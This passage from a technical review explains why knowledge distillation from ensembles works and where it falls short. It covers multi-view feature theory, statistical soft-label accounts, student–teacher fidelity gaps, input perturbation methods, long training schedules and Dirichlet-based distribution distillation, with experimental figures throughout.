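| Features learned | Image with v₁, v₂ and weak v₃ | Image with v₁ and weak v₃ |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₃ | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
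| v₁ and v₄ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| v₂ and v₃ | (1, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| v₂ and v₄ | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | (1, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.05) |

Two of the four networks fail on the second image because they never learned v₁. The average still favours class 1 by a wide margin, since the two networks that learned v₁ give class 1 a high score and the others give neither class a strong score. An ensemble therefore needs only some of its members to learn each feature. With ten members, the chance that all of them miss v₁ is 1 in 1,024.

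Suppose a student has learned v₂ and v₄. On the first image it outputs (1, 0), which is correct, so training on the ordinary label would barely change it. But the ensemble's target is (1, 0.05). To raise its class 2 score on images that contain a weak v₃, the student has to respond to v₃. Half of all class 1 images contain a weak v₃, so it has plenty of examples to learn from. Afterwards it can also recognise class 2 images in which v₃ is the only strong feature, even though it learned v₃ from class 1 images, much as Hinton's student learned about threes from other digits.

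### The error bounds

The formal version replaces the two classes with a large number k. Each class has two features, all features are orthogonal vectors, and each input consists of k² patches, a few of which contain features while the rest contain mostly noise. There are no wrong labels. A small fraction μ of the inputs are single-view, meaning that one of the correct class's features is much weaker than usual. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed version of the usual ReLU activation, and gradient descent trains it from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the following bounds on test error hold with high probability when k is large enough:

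| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Single model | between 0.49μ and 0.51μ |
| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ |
| Self-distilled model | at most 0.26μ |

Their introduction gives a looser 0.01μ for the ensemble and its student. All four models classify the training set perfectly.

A single model learns one of the two features for nearly every class, so it misclassifies about half the single-view inputs. The number of ensemble members needed to cover both features grows very slowly with the number of classes, k.

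The bound for self-distillation needs an extra assumption, that the two features of a class are about equally strong. Two networks are trained separately on the labels, and the second is then trained further to match the first. For half the classes, they learned different features, and the second network ends up with both. For the other half, they learned the same feature, so the second network gains nothing. It ends up with three quarters of all features and fails on a quarter of the single-view inputs. This is why Allen-Zhu and Li describe self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two networks followed by distillation.

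Their experiments used a simpler procedure, training a new student on the first network's outputs, and they report that both procedures gave almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the self-distilled students achieved between 0.29 and 0.70 of the ten-member ensemble's gain, which is at least compatible with the theorem's value of about one half. Using ten teachers instead of one added only 0.16 to 0.91 points, so a student can get much of the ensemble's benefit from a single teacher.

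The bound for the student fits the data less well. In the theorem, the student keeps almost all of the gain, whereas the real students on CIFAR-100 lost between 16% and 60% of it. The theorem shows that complete transfer is possible under ideal conditions, but it does not explain why real students fall short.

### Networks with fixed features

If students improve by learning new features, distillation should fail for models that can't learn any. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which replaces a network f by a linear approximation around its random starting weights W₀:

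f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩

The gradient ∇f(W₀, x) acts as a fixed set of features, and training only adjusts the weight on each one. Models with different seeds have different features.

One fixed-feature model, based on a ten-layer ResNet, reached 31.90% accuracy on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ten reached 38.32%, but the distilled student reached only 31.38%, slightly worse than the single model. Across thirteen experiments with fixed-feature models, the student kept at most 0.16 of the ensemble's gain over the single model, and in eleven of them the fraction was negative. The single-model baseline was the best of ten runs, which makes these fractions somewhat too low, but the contrast with ordinary networks is still very clear. Training the ten linear models jointly gave 41.47%, better than the ensemble. The benefit here comes from having more features, and a student with its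 own smaller set cannot reproduce it.

The theory also implies that averaging distilled students should gain little, since each student already has all the features. On CIFAR-100, averaging ten students improved accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points over a single student, compared with 3.2 to 5.2 points for the original networks. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as a sign that the students had learned most of the ensemble's features. In three of the six cases, the ensemble of students beat the original ensemble, though by less than 0.2 points. A two-point gain is still sizeable, so some of the students must have differed quite a lot in what they had learned.

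Direct evidence that images have several usable features comes from experiments on the intermediate outputs of a trained ResNet. In one experiment, eight networks trained on all 128 channels of the output, and eight more each trained on a different eighth of the channels. The average accuracy of a single network fell from 78.53% with all the channels to 74.93% with an eighth of them, but the ensemble's accuracy hardly changed, going from 81.84% to 81.74%. The eight networks together still had access to all the channels. When every network instead received the channels averaged in groups of eight, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 79.14%.

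They also generated artificial data from Gaussian distributions, which lack this structure, and found that ensembles barely helped. On one such task, the ensemble had 91.7% accuracy and the single model 92.1%, but the single model was again the best of ten. Given the standard deviations they report, around 0.5 to 1 point, the best of ten would typically be about 0.8 to 1.5 points above the average, so the ensembles may have helped a little.

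### Repeated self-distillation

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* that the benefit of self-distillation was not only a result of badly trained teachers. With better training settings and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), their ResNet18 teacher reached 78.22% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and its student reached 80.71%.

Pham and colleagues then made each student the teacher of the next. Eleven of twelve settings improved in the first round, but only two improved in every round. In one setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80% after one round, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Under the multi-view account, accuracy should keep rising, because each student adds its own features to those it inherits and the share of missing features falls from a half to a quarter to an eighth. They conclude that this account may not be enough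 to explain self-distillation.

I would be cautious about how much this counts against the theory, given the size of the effects.

After the first round, accuracy mostly changes by 0.1 points or less, with standard deviations of up to 0.17 over three runs, and CIFAR-10 leaves little room for improvement at these accuracies. Allen-Zhu and Li had noted that repeating self-distillation adds very little. Their theorem covers only one round, with two networks that learned their features independently. Later students may not meet this condition, and Pham and colleagues found that the student's logits moved closer to its teacher's with each generation.

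They also treat it as a contradiction that an ensemble of two to nine networks always beat its student. Allen-Zhu and Li's own results show the same shortfall, so the theorem overstates how well distillation works in real networks. But students did improve as the number of teachers grew, as one would expect if more teachers cover more features.

Their alternative explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slowly. They measured flatness by the curvature of the loss, and on CIFAR-10 students had lower curvature than their teachers. But the link to accuracy is weak. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) but had higher curvature. The second student had less than half the first one's total curvature but was less accurate. On CIFAR-10,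 a training method designed to find flat minima produced a ResNet18 with higher curvature than the self-distilled students and equal or better accuracy in nearly every setting.

### Soft labels as less noisy targets

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives an explanation that needs no assumptions about features. It starts from the true class probabilities p*(c | x). If x is a blurred photograph, and 70% of photographs like it show cats and 30% show dogs, then p* is (0.7, 0.3). An ordinary label is a single random draw from this distribution.

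Suppose the student gives cat a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.223 if the label happens to be "cat" and 1.609 if it is "dog", so the average is 0.639 with a variance of 0.40. With p* itself as the soft label, the loss is always 0.639. Both kinds of label give the right loss on average, but the soft label removes the randomness of the draw. For N training examples and a fixed student f with loss ℓ, the variance of the training loss falls by:

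(1/N) · E_x[ Var_{y|x} ℓ(y, f(x)) ]

The training loss then predicts the loss on new data more reliably. In a test on artificial data with known probabilities, students trained on p* were considerably more accurate than students trained on ordinary labels when examples were few, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

A real teacher's probabilities pₜ are only estimates of p*. Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the student's training loss R̃ and its true expected loss R, where C is a constant:

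E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ (1/N) · Var[Σ_c pₜ(c | x) ℓ(c, f(x))] + C · (E‖pₜ(x) − p*(x)‖)²

The second term is large when the teacher's probabilities are poor, even if its predictions are accurate. On CIFAR-100, teachers with 8 to 56 layers became steadily more accurate with depth, but their log-loss and calibration were best at 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. This suggests that ensembles make good teachers partly because averaging makes the probability estimates less dependent on any one training run. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) gives a related bias-variance analysis, and the review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still uses Menon's result to explain why the most accurate teacher isn't always the best.

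The bound assumes that the teacher and student use separate training samples, which was not the case in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. A more basic limitation is that if every image clearly belongs to one class, p* is itself an ordinary label and there is no variance to remove. Allen-Zhu and Li make a similar point when they argue that ensembles help on CIFAR even though it has almost no label noise. They add that their single models varied in accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points between seeds. That small variation doesn't rule out a variance explanation, because networks with the same accuracy can still make different predictions for individual images.

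The statistical account explains the results better when some labels are wrong. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) found that a ResNet-34 student's advantage over its teacher grew with the number of corrupted labels. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) explains such gains as the effect of averaging predictions over similar examples, so that correctly labelled images outweigh a mislabelled one. In its analysis, further rounds of distillation make the student tolerate more label noise.

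A student can benefit from distillation without learning new features, at least when the labels are noisy. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) separates noise reduction from feature learning by training only the last layer of a ResNet, which keeps the features fixed, on cats and dogs with noisy labels. Self-distillation still improved performance by about 5% with a moderate amount of data, but hardly at all with a large amount.

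### Tests from 2026

*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) extended the statistical account to the training process. With ordinary labels, individual examples still push the weights in different directions even at the best solution. If the student trains on the true class probabilities and can represent them, every example's gradient is zero at that solution, so training can settle. In the paper's experiments, students of Bayesian teachers were up to 4.27% more accurate than students of ordinary teachers and had up to 30% less noise in training. Both figures are best cases, but they fit the idea that better probability estimates make better teachers.

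Training an ensemble's members from different random seeds may not be enough for them to cover all the useful features. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), ensembles whose members had an incentive to learn different features did substantially better than ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds. A student can't learn from an ensemble the features that all its members missed.

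Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, tried to count features directly. They compared 20 ordinary ResNet-18s, 20 distilled ones (the students) and 20 of the much larger ResNet-152 teachers on CIFAR-100, grouping similar activation patterns from different networks into common features. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the ordinary networks shared 96, so distillation had made the students more like their teachers. But the students used fewer features per image, about 60 compared with 71 for the ordinary networks, and Kang and Kim conclude that distillation removes rare features rather than adding new ones.

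This seems to contradict the multi-view account, but the way features were counted makes this uncertain. A feature counts as used if any of the 20 networks in a group uses it, and each network contributes at most 50. The lower number could therefore mean that the students were more alike, which is also what Allen-Zhu and Li found when they averaged their students. The teachers were also single networks, which used only about 59 features per image by the same count, so the students had no larger set of features to learn from. A much better test would use an ensemble as the teacher and count each student's features separately.

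## Why the student does not match the ensemble

Students often disagree with their ensembles on a tenth or more of the test inputs, and making the student larger closes little of the gap. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, looked for the cause in experiments on images and text. They distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right.

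### Measuring fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs for which the student and the teacher predict the same class:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(student) = ŷᵢ(teacher)]

Predictive KL takes all the probabilities into account. It is the average divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's:

predictive KL = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(p̄(· | xᵢ) ‖ q(· | xᵢ))

Top-class agreement and divergence can rank students in opposite orders. If the ensemble outputs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), a student that outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) agrees on the top class but has a divergence of 0.607 nats. A student that outputs (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) disagrees on the top class but has a divergence of only 0.008 nats.

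High agreement doesn't prove that the student copied the teacher. Two networks that each classify 95% of the test set correctly must agree on at least 90% of it, even if neither has seen the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how well a teacher agreed with the student of another, separately trained teacher. It often agreed with that student nearly as well as with its own, which means that much of the agreement between a teacher and its own student came from both having learned the same task.

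*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found a similarly small effect on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training disagreed with a ResNet-50 on 26.4% of test images, and one distilled from the ResNet-50 disagreed on 23.5%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their output probabilities, a symmetric relative of KL, fell proportionally more, from 0.260 to 0.106, but a random control version of distillation lowered it to 0.099. A lower divergence is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless compared with such a control. The same caution applies to *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle physics paper in which distillation lowered the KL divergence for all 30 teacher–student pairs, by more than half on average.

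### From near-perfect copying to a large gap

Distillation can work almost perfectly on an easy task. Stanton and colleagues trained the teacher, a small convolutional network called LeNet-5, on only 200 MNIST digits, so its accuracy was only 84% to 86% and the student had many mistakes to copy. The student had the same architecture and trained on the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 extra images of handwritten characters. With enough extra images, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images and matched its accuracy.

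They then distilled one ResNet-56 into another on CIFAR-100, adding synthetic images from a generative adversarial network to the transfer set. Agreement between student and teacher rose as they added images but stayed below 80%. With an ensemble of three ResNet-56s as the teacher, more synthetic images again improved agreement but left a significant gap. With an ensemble of five, ordinary distillation at a temperature of 4 gave 84.5% agreement. The best variation they tried reached 86%, so even that student chose a different class from its ensemble on about one image in seven.

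These students trained on soft labels alone. Adding the correct labels to the loss tended to lower fidelity.

### Explanations that fail

The student may be too small to match the ensemble. Size can't explain a mismatch when the teacher is a single network with the same architecture, because the student could match it exactly by using the same weights. An average of five networks could still be harder to represent, so Stanton and colleagues also tried deeper students, but doubling the depth added at most 2 to 3 points of agreement. Extra capacity had helped Korattikara's students much more, but on a far simpler task.

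The gap isn't specific to ResNets either. With five members of an older architecture, VGG-16, agreement on CIFAR-100 never exceeded 85%. It also appeared on ImageNet, with ResNet-50s, and on a text task, where recurrent networks judged whether film reviews from IMDB were positive or negative:

| | Members | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | Predictive KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
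| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% | 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 0.064 |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |

Measured against the one-member teacher as the single-model baseline, the student distilled from five members retained 42% of the ensemble's accuracy gain on ImageNet and 63% on IMDB.

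Surprisingly, larger ensembles were easier to copy. On CIFAR-100, the student's agreement with the ensemble kept rising as the ensemble grew to twelve members, although the student's accuracy hardly improved beyond four. Stanton and colleagues suggest that agreement rises because averaging more members smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes, but they didn't test this.

### Too few informative inputs

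Two students can match the teacher equally well on the transfer set and differ on other inputs. If this is the problem, a transfer set with a wider range of inputs should help to single out the faithful student.

Stanton and colleagues tested this with several kinds of data augmentation. Mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel in random proportions, gave the highest fidelity. It normally blends the labels too, but here the teacher labelled the blended image. Mixup produced the 86% agreement mentioned above, only 1.5 points better than the usual flips and small shifts. Adding random noise images or photographs of house numbers reduced both accuracy and fidelity.

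To test whether the student needed images that the ensemble hadn't trained on, they split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained ensembles on one half, and distilled them on either half or on both. Students distilled on only the new half were more faithful to the ensemble than those distilled on only the old half, but less accurate. Using both halves gave the best results, with agreement of around 85%. Better inputs helped a little in each of these experiments, but agreement never came close to the level on MNIST.

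### Failure on the training data

The student may also fail to match the teacher on the inputs it trains on. When the training images were augmented with flips and small shifts, ResNet-56 students agreed with their teachers on almost all of them. With 50,000 synthetic images in the transfer set, agreement on the training data fell to 95%. Rotations, vertical flips or colour changes reduced it to between 80% and 90%, and all three together reduced it to 60% when the teacher was a single network. Yet the combined augmentations gave better agreement on test images than some milder ones. The student can learn more about the teacher from more varied inputs, but those inputs are also harder to fit.

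A simpler experiment used a ResNet-20 as both teacher and student. After 300 epochs (passes through the training data), they agreed on 79% of the training images. After 5,000 epochs they agreed on 83%, and a different optimiser, Adam, did worse. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights θₜ and random weights θᵣ:

θ = λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ

With λ at 0.25 or below, training got stuck in a poor solution. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A nearly perfect solution therefore existed, but gradient training found it only when it started nearby. Giving the student the teacher's initial random weights did not change test agreement, which was 77% in both cases.

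Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimisation is a root cause of low fidelity. The evidence is strong when the inputs are varied or the network is small. It is weaker for the ResNet-56 students trained with ordinary augmentation, which matched their ensembles on nearly every training image but still disagreed with them on about 15% of test images. This disagreement must arise mainly because matching the ensemble on the training images does not determine what a student predicts on other images.

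### When closer copying helps

A student can only be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing with it. More precisely:

student accuracy − teacher accuracy = P(only the student is right) − P(only the teacher is right)

On ImageNet, a student distilled from a single ResNet-50 disagreed with its teacher on 14.5% of test images and was 0.5 percentage points more accurate, so it corrected slightly more of the teacher's mistakes than it added. The multi-view and statistical accounts in the previous section may explain this. Copying the teacher more closely would have removed both the corrections and the new mistakes, and the small gain in accuracy with them.

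The student distilled from five ResNet-50s disagreed with the ensemble on 11.6% of images and was 1.1 points less accurate. An ensemble performs better than the student would if trained alone, so most disagreements that affect accuracy are new mistakes by the student, which copying the ensemble more closely generally removes. Accordingly, in the experiment with synthetic CIFAR-100 images, higher fidelity came with slightly higher accuracy for the student distilled from three networks, but with lower accuracy for the student distilled from one.

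This is only a tendency. Even with ensemble teachers, the most faithful student was not always the most accurate, although it was always the best calibrated. Fidelity is also not always harmful when the teacher is the same size as the student. In self-distillation on small datasets, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students gained more accuracy when they agreed more with their teachers, though agreement again never reached 100%. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses cases in which the teacher has missed part of the task's structure, so the student's error on the real task stops falling even as the student keeps getting closer to its teacher.

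### Inputs that expose disagreement

A student may also learn little about how the ensemble's members differ if it trains on the same images they did. Large image classifiers fit their training images almost perfectly, so five members might all give a training photograph of a cat a probability above 0.999 for "cat". Their average is then nearly an ordinary label, even if the five networks would disagree sharply about a new photograph. A high temperature recovers some of the differences. Stanton and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1, a student distilled from three ResNet-56s was no better than a student distilled from one, but at 4 the extra members helped.

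Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, changed the inputs instead. For each training image x, they picked one member r at random and drew a random number w_c between −1 and 1 for every class. They then moved the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of that member's probabilities:

g = ∇ₓ Σ_c w_c p_r(c | x)

x̃ = x + η · g / ‖g‖

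Here η is a small step size, 1/255 in the experiments. If the random numbers are 0.9 for dog and −0.7 for cat, the change shifts member r's prediction for a cat photograph slightly towards dog. The other members' predictions usually shift too, but by different amounts and towards different classes. All members then label the changed image x̃, and the student trains on these labels. It learns how the members' predictions change around each training image as well as what they are at the image itself.

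Random noise of the same kind hardly affected the members' disagreement. Pushing images towards a wrong answer lowered the students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 93.32%, compared with 93.98% for unchanged images. The aim is to find inputs where the members disagree but their predictions remain informative.

In the main experiments, the student was itself a lightweight ensemble of four subnetworks that share most of their weights. The section on students with separate members covers this design. The table gives the results for wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, and its last column is the calibration error after dividing each model's logits by the temperature that works best on a validation set.

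| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 82.52% | 0.676 | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Student architecture, correct labels | 80.34% | 0.900 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Student, original images | 80.51% | 0.803 | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Student, random noise | 80.39% | 0.816 | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Student, perturbed images | 81.88% | 0.680 | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The retained fraction of accuracy rose from 0.08 with the original images to 0.71 with the perturbed ones. The large improvement in ECE disappeared after rescaling, so rescaling alone could have produced it. NLL still improved after rescaling, from 0.744 to 0.674, which suggests that the perturbations improved the predictions themselves. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations lowered ECE from 3.8% to 2.8% before rescaling and left accuracy about the same.

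It isn't clear how much of this carries over to a student that needs only one pass. In *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a student with several subnetworks, then averaged their weights into a single network. On CIFAR-100, using somewhat narrower networks, the averaged network reached 79.3% accuracy with a version of the 2021 perturbation and 79.5% without it.

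The new paper therefore chose inputs on which the members disagree and the student's subnetworks agree. It measured disagreement by the KL divergence between pairs of networks and moved each image in the direction that increases the members' disagreement minus the subnetworks' disagreement. The student's accuracy rose to 80.0%, compared with 81.4% for the ensemble of four. Its ECE fell from 12.4% to 6.7%, but after rescaling it fell only from 4.6% to 4.1%.

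In a second experiment in the 2022 paper, with ResNet-18s on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, the students retained much more of the ensemble's accuracy gain than of its calibration gain. Ordinary distillation retained 0.91 of the accuracy gain and the new method 0.97, but they retained only 0.06 and 0.24 of the gain in ECE before rescaling. After rescaling, the network trained on correct labels had an ECE of 3.1%, better than the 4.4% from ordinary distillation and the 3.8% from the new method.

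### Long training on matching inputs

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, got much better results from standard distillation by changing how they presented the images. Most image classifiers train on random crops. If the teacher labels the whole photograph once and the student sees only a crop, the label may not fit. For example, the teacher's soft label for a photograph of a cat beside a dog might be split between the two, while the student's crop shows only the cat. They gave the teacher and student the same crop, added mixup, trained without the correct labels, and ran training for far longer than usual.

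Their teacher was a very large ResNet with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The student was a ResNet-50, which needs about a tenth of the computation. The table shows its accuracy by number of epochs:

| | 90 | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (best setting) | 76.59% | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
| Soft labels stored in advance | 76.45% | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
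| Same crop for both | 78.05% | 80.08% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
| Same crop and mixup | 78.00% | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

Stored soft labels were no better than correct labels, and training on either for too long reduced accuracy. When the teacher and student saw the same crops, the student was still improving after 9,600 epochs. Mixup made no difference in short runs, so someone who tested it for only 90 epochs would have rejected it.

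Very long training mattered even more on small datasets. On a set of flower photographs with only 1,020 training images, the student's accuracy was 77.5% after 1,000 epochs, 92.8% after 10,000 and 96.9% after a million, compared with 97.8% for the teacher. The training images should still resemble the ones the student will classify. Students learning to identify cat and dog breeds did best when trained on pet photographs, while a student trained only on pictures of food, with the teacher's soft labels for those breeds, reached roughly 30% accuracy on pets.

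Most of these experiments used one teacher, but Beyer and colleagues also averaged the logits of two, one of which took higher-resolution images as input. A student trained on the average reached 82.82% on ImageNet, compared with 82.64% for a student of the high-resolution teacher alone. The second teacher added only 0.18 points after 9,600 epochs, much less than matching crops or training longer did.

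Beyer and colleagues describe their method as matching the teacher's function, but they report accuracy, not agreement. On the pet photographs, teacher and student both had about 91% accuracy, so they could disagree on as many as 18% of the images. Stanton and colleagues also tried matching views, mixup and longer training, which improved accuracy but left a large gap between the teacher's and student's predictions. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

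Matching crops also increase the computation needed for distillation, because the ensemble has to label every new crop. In the earlier example with five members, a million inputs and 30 epochs, labelling would take 150 million forward passes instead of 5 million. The student would then have to make about 60 million predictions, up from 24 million, before distillation saved computation overall.

The benefit of very long training may not extend to language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that, with enough text, distillation from the best possible teacher only matched ordinary training on the same text, and distillation from other teachers was worse.

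### Perturbed text for language models

Changing the inputs seems to help language models. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a single teacher to train small language models from scratch. A language model represents each token as a vector, so one can blend two tokens much as mixup blends two images. Early in training, the teacher and student both received perturbed text, and the student learned to match the teacher's predictions for it. The rest of training was ordinary distillation on clean text.

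The best perturbation merged each pair of neighbouring tokens for the first 30% of training. It lowered the loss of a student with 135 million parameters on new text by 0.025 nats per token, more than the 0.017 nats that distillation had gained over ordinary training. For a student with 500 million parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.020 nats and raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 52.5% to 53.5%. Applying the perturbation for 70% of training made the smaller student worse than one trained without a teacher.

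The teacher's predictions for the perturbed text accounted for most of the benefit. When Cai and colleagues added random noise to the tokens, perturbing only the teacher's input gave about 90% of the gain from perturbing both inputs, while perturbing only the student's gave about a third. Softening the teacher's predictions on clean text had almost no effect.

The reason this works is less clear. The students' responses to a small change in the input were almost uncorrelated with the teacher's, so they hadn't learned how its predictions change around each text, which is what Nam's perturbations were meant to teach. Cai and colleagues suggest that noise discourages the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions. In support of this, averaging the teacher's predictions over four random perturbations gave a gain of 0.008 nats, compared with 0.012 for a single perturbation.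 But that comparison used only two random seeds, and the difference was about as large as the variation between them.

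## Teaching the student the spread of predictions

Mean distillation loses information about where the members disagreed. Distribution distillation aims to keep it by changing what the student outputs. In the version Malinin and colleagues proposed, one forward pass produces a distribution over the predictions that different members might make. Both the average prediction and the members' disagreement can be calculated from this distribution.

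### The Dirichlet distribution

If the three classes are cat, dog and fox, each member's prediction can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for complete certainty in one class, and the centre stands for equal probabilities. For each photograph, the ensemble produces a cloud of points, which is tight when the members agree and wide when they disagree.

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to describe such a cloud. It has one positive parameter α_c for each class, and its density at a probability vector π is:

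Dir(π | α) = [Γ(α₀) / Π_c Γ(α_c)] · Π_c π_c^(α_c − 1), where α₀ = Σ_c α_c

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers. The factor in square brackets only makes the total probability equal 1. For class c, the average of the cloud is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, called the concentration. With α = (1, 1, 1), every point in the triangle is equally likely. Larger parameters gather the points around the average, while parameters below 1 push them towards the edges and corners.

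The student computes logits z_c and sets α_c = exp(z_c), so its average prediction is the softmax of its logits. Adding the same constant to every logit, which has no effect in an ordinary classifier, here multiplies the concentration while leaving the average prediction unchanged. The student can therefore represent the spread without additional outputs.

The uncertainty measures have exact formulas. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, as before, and the data uncertainty is the average entropy over the whole cloud:

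data uncertainty = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ_c (α_c/α₀) ψ(α_c + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. Knowledge uncertainty is again the difference between the two. The table compares two Dirichlets with the same average prediction for cat, dog and fox.

| | Dirichlet A | Dirichlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (50, 40, 10) | (1, 0.8, 0.2) |
| Concentration | 100 | 2 |
| Average prediction | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
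| Standard deviation of the cat probability | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.943 nats | 0.943 nats |
| Data uncertainty | 0.933 nats | 0.626 nats |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 0.010 nats | 0.317 nats |

Both students give cat a probability of 0.5. Student A's output describes members that nearly all agree on this value, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the photograph. Student B's output describes members whose predictions range over much of the triangle. A's logits are the same as B's with 3.9 added to each.

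### Fitting the Dirichlet to the members

Malinin and colleagues trained the student by maximum likelihood, which means giving the members' actual predictions as high a density as possible. The loss for an input x is the average of −ln Dir(pₘ | α) over the M members. Written out in full, it is:

L(x) = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) − Σ_c (α_c − 1) · (1/M) Σₘ ln pₘ(c | x)

This loss depends on the members only through their average log-probabilities, which are enough to detect disagreement. Suppose there are two classes and two members. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the average log-probability of each class is ln 0.5, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the Dirichlet's concentration grows. If they predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) instead, the average probability of each class is still 0.5, but the average log-probability falls to ln 0.3, and the best-fitting Dirichlet has a concentration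 of about 1.3. The cross-entropy used for mean distillation is the same in both cases.

This loss was hard to minimise on photographs because gradient training works poorly when the two distributions overlap so little. The members give nearly all the probability to one class on their training images, while the student's Dirichlet at first mostly covers less confident predictions. With ten classes and every α_c equal to 1, the chance of drawing a prediction above 0.99 for a particular class is only 10⁻¹⁸.

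Malinin and colleagues solved this with temperature annealing. They softened the members' predictions with a temperature T, as in mean distillation, and set the student's Dirichlet parameters to exp(z_c/T). A high temperature moves the members' predictions closer to uniform and to each other, which makes them easy for a Dirichlet to fit. They kept the temperature at 10 for the first part of training, then lowered it steadily to 1 so that the student learned the members' real spread. Starting temperatures below 5 didn't work well, and those above 10 gave no significant further gain.

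Annealing made the student less accurate in mean distillation, so it is a remedy specific to the loss that teaches the spread of predictions. The researchers also mixed a very small uniform component into each member's prediction, because a probability rounded to zero would have made the loss infinite. Twenty members gave better results than five, but using more than twenty gave no clear gain.

### The three spirals

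Malinin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, made up of points in a plane, with three classes that each formed a spiral arm. The arms became noisier further from the centre, so the classes overlapped. An ensemble of 100 networks, trained on 1,000 points per class, had an error of 12.37%, compared with 13.21% for a single network. The error was 12.39% after mean distillation and 12.47% after distribution distillation, so the students retained 0.98 and 0.88 of the ensemble's gain. Malinin and colleagues suggest that learning the spread takes up some of the student's capacity, but the students' results differ by only two or three of the 3,000 test points.

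The student correctly showed high data uncertainty where the arms overlapped. But far from the training data, where the ensemble's members disagreed, it wrongly showed low knowledge uncertainty in large areas. It had learned only from the training points, which didn't determine what it should output elsewhere.

The researchers then sampled a thick ring of points around the spirals and added these points, with the ensemble's predictions for them, to the transfer set. The student's knowledge uncertainty then rose outside the spirals, as it should, while its classification error increased only to 12.50%. The extra points needed no class labels. Training earlier Dirichlet networks, called prior networks, required specifying which inputs were unfamiliar, whereas here the ensemble members' disagreement provided this information.

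A ring can surround the data completely in two dimensions, but no practical set of photographs covers every kind of unfamiliar image, so the repair is probably easier in two dimensions than on real tasks. The student still detected unfamiliar images better than a mean-distilled one in most tests on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. The section on calibration and unfamiliar inputs covers these results.

### Thousands of classes

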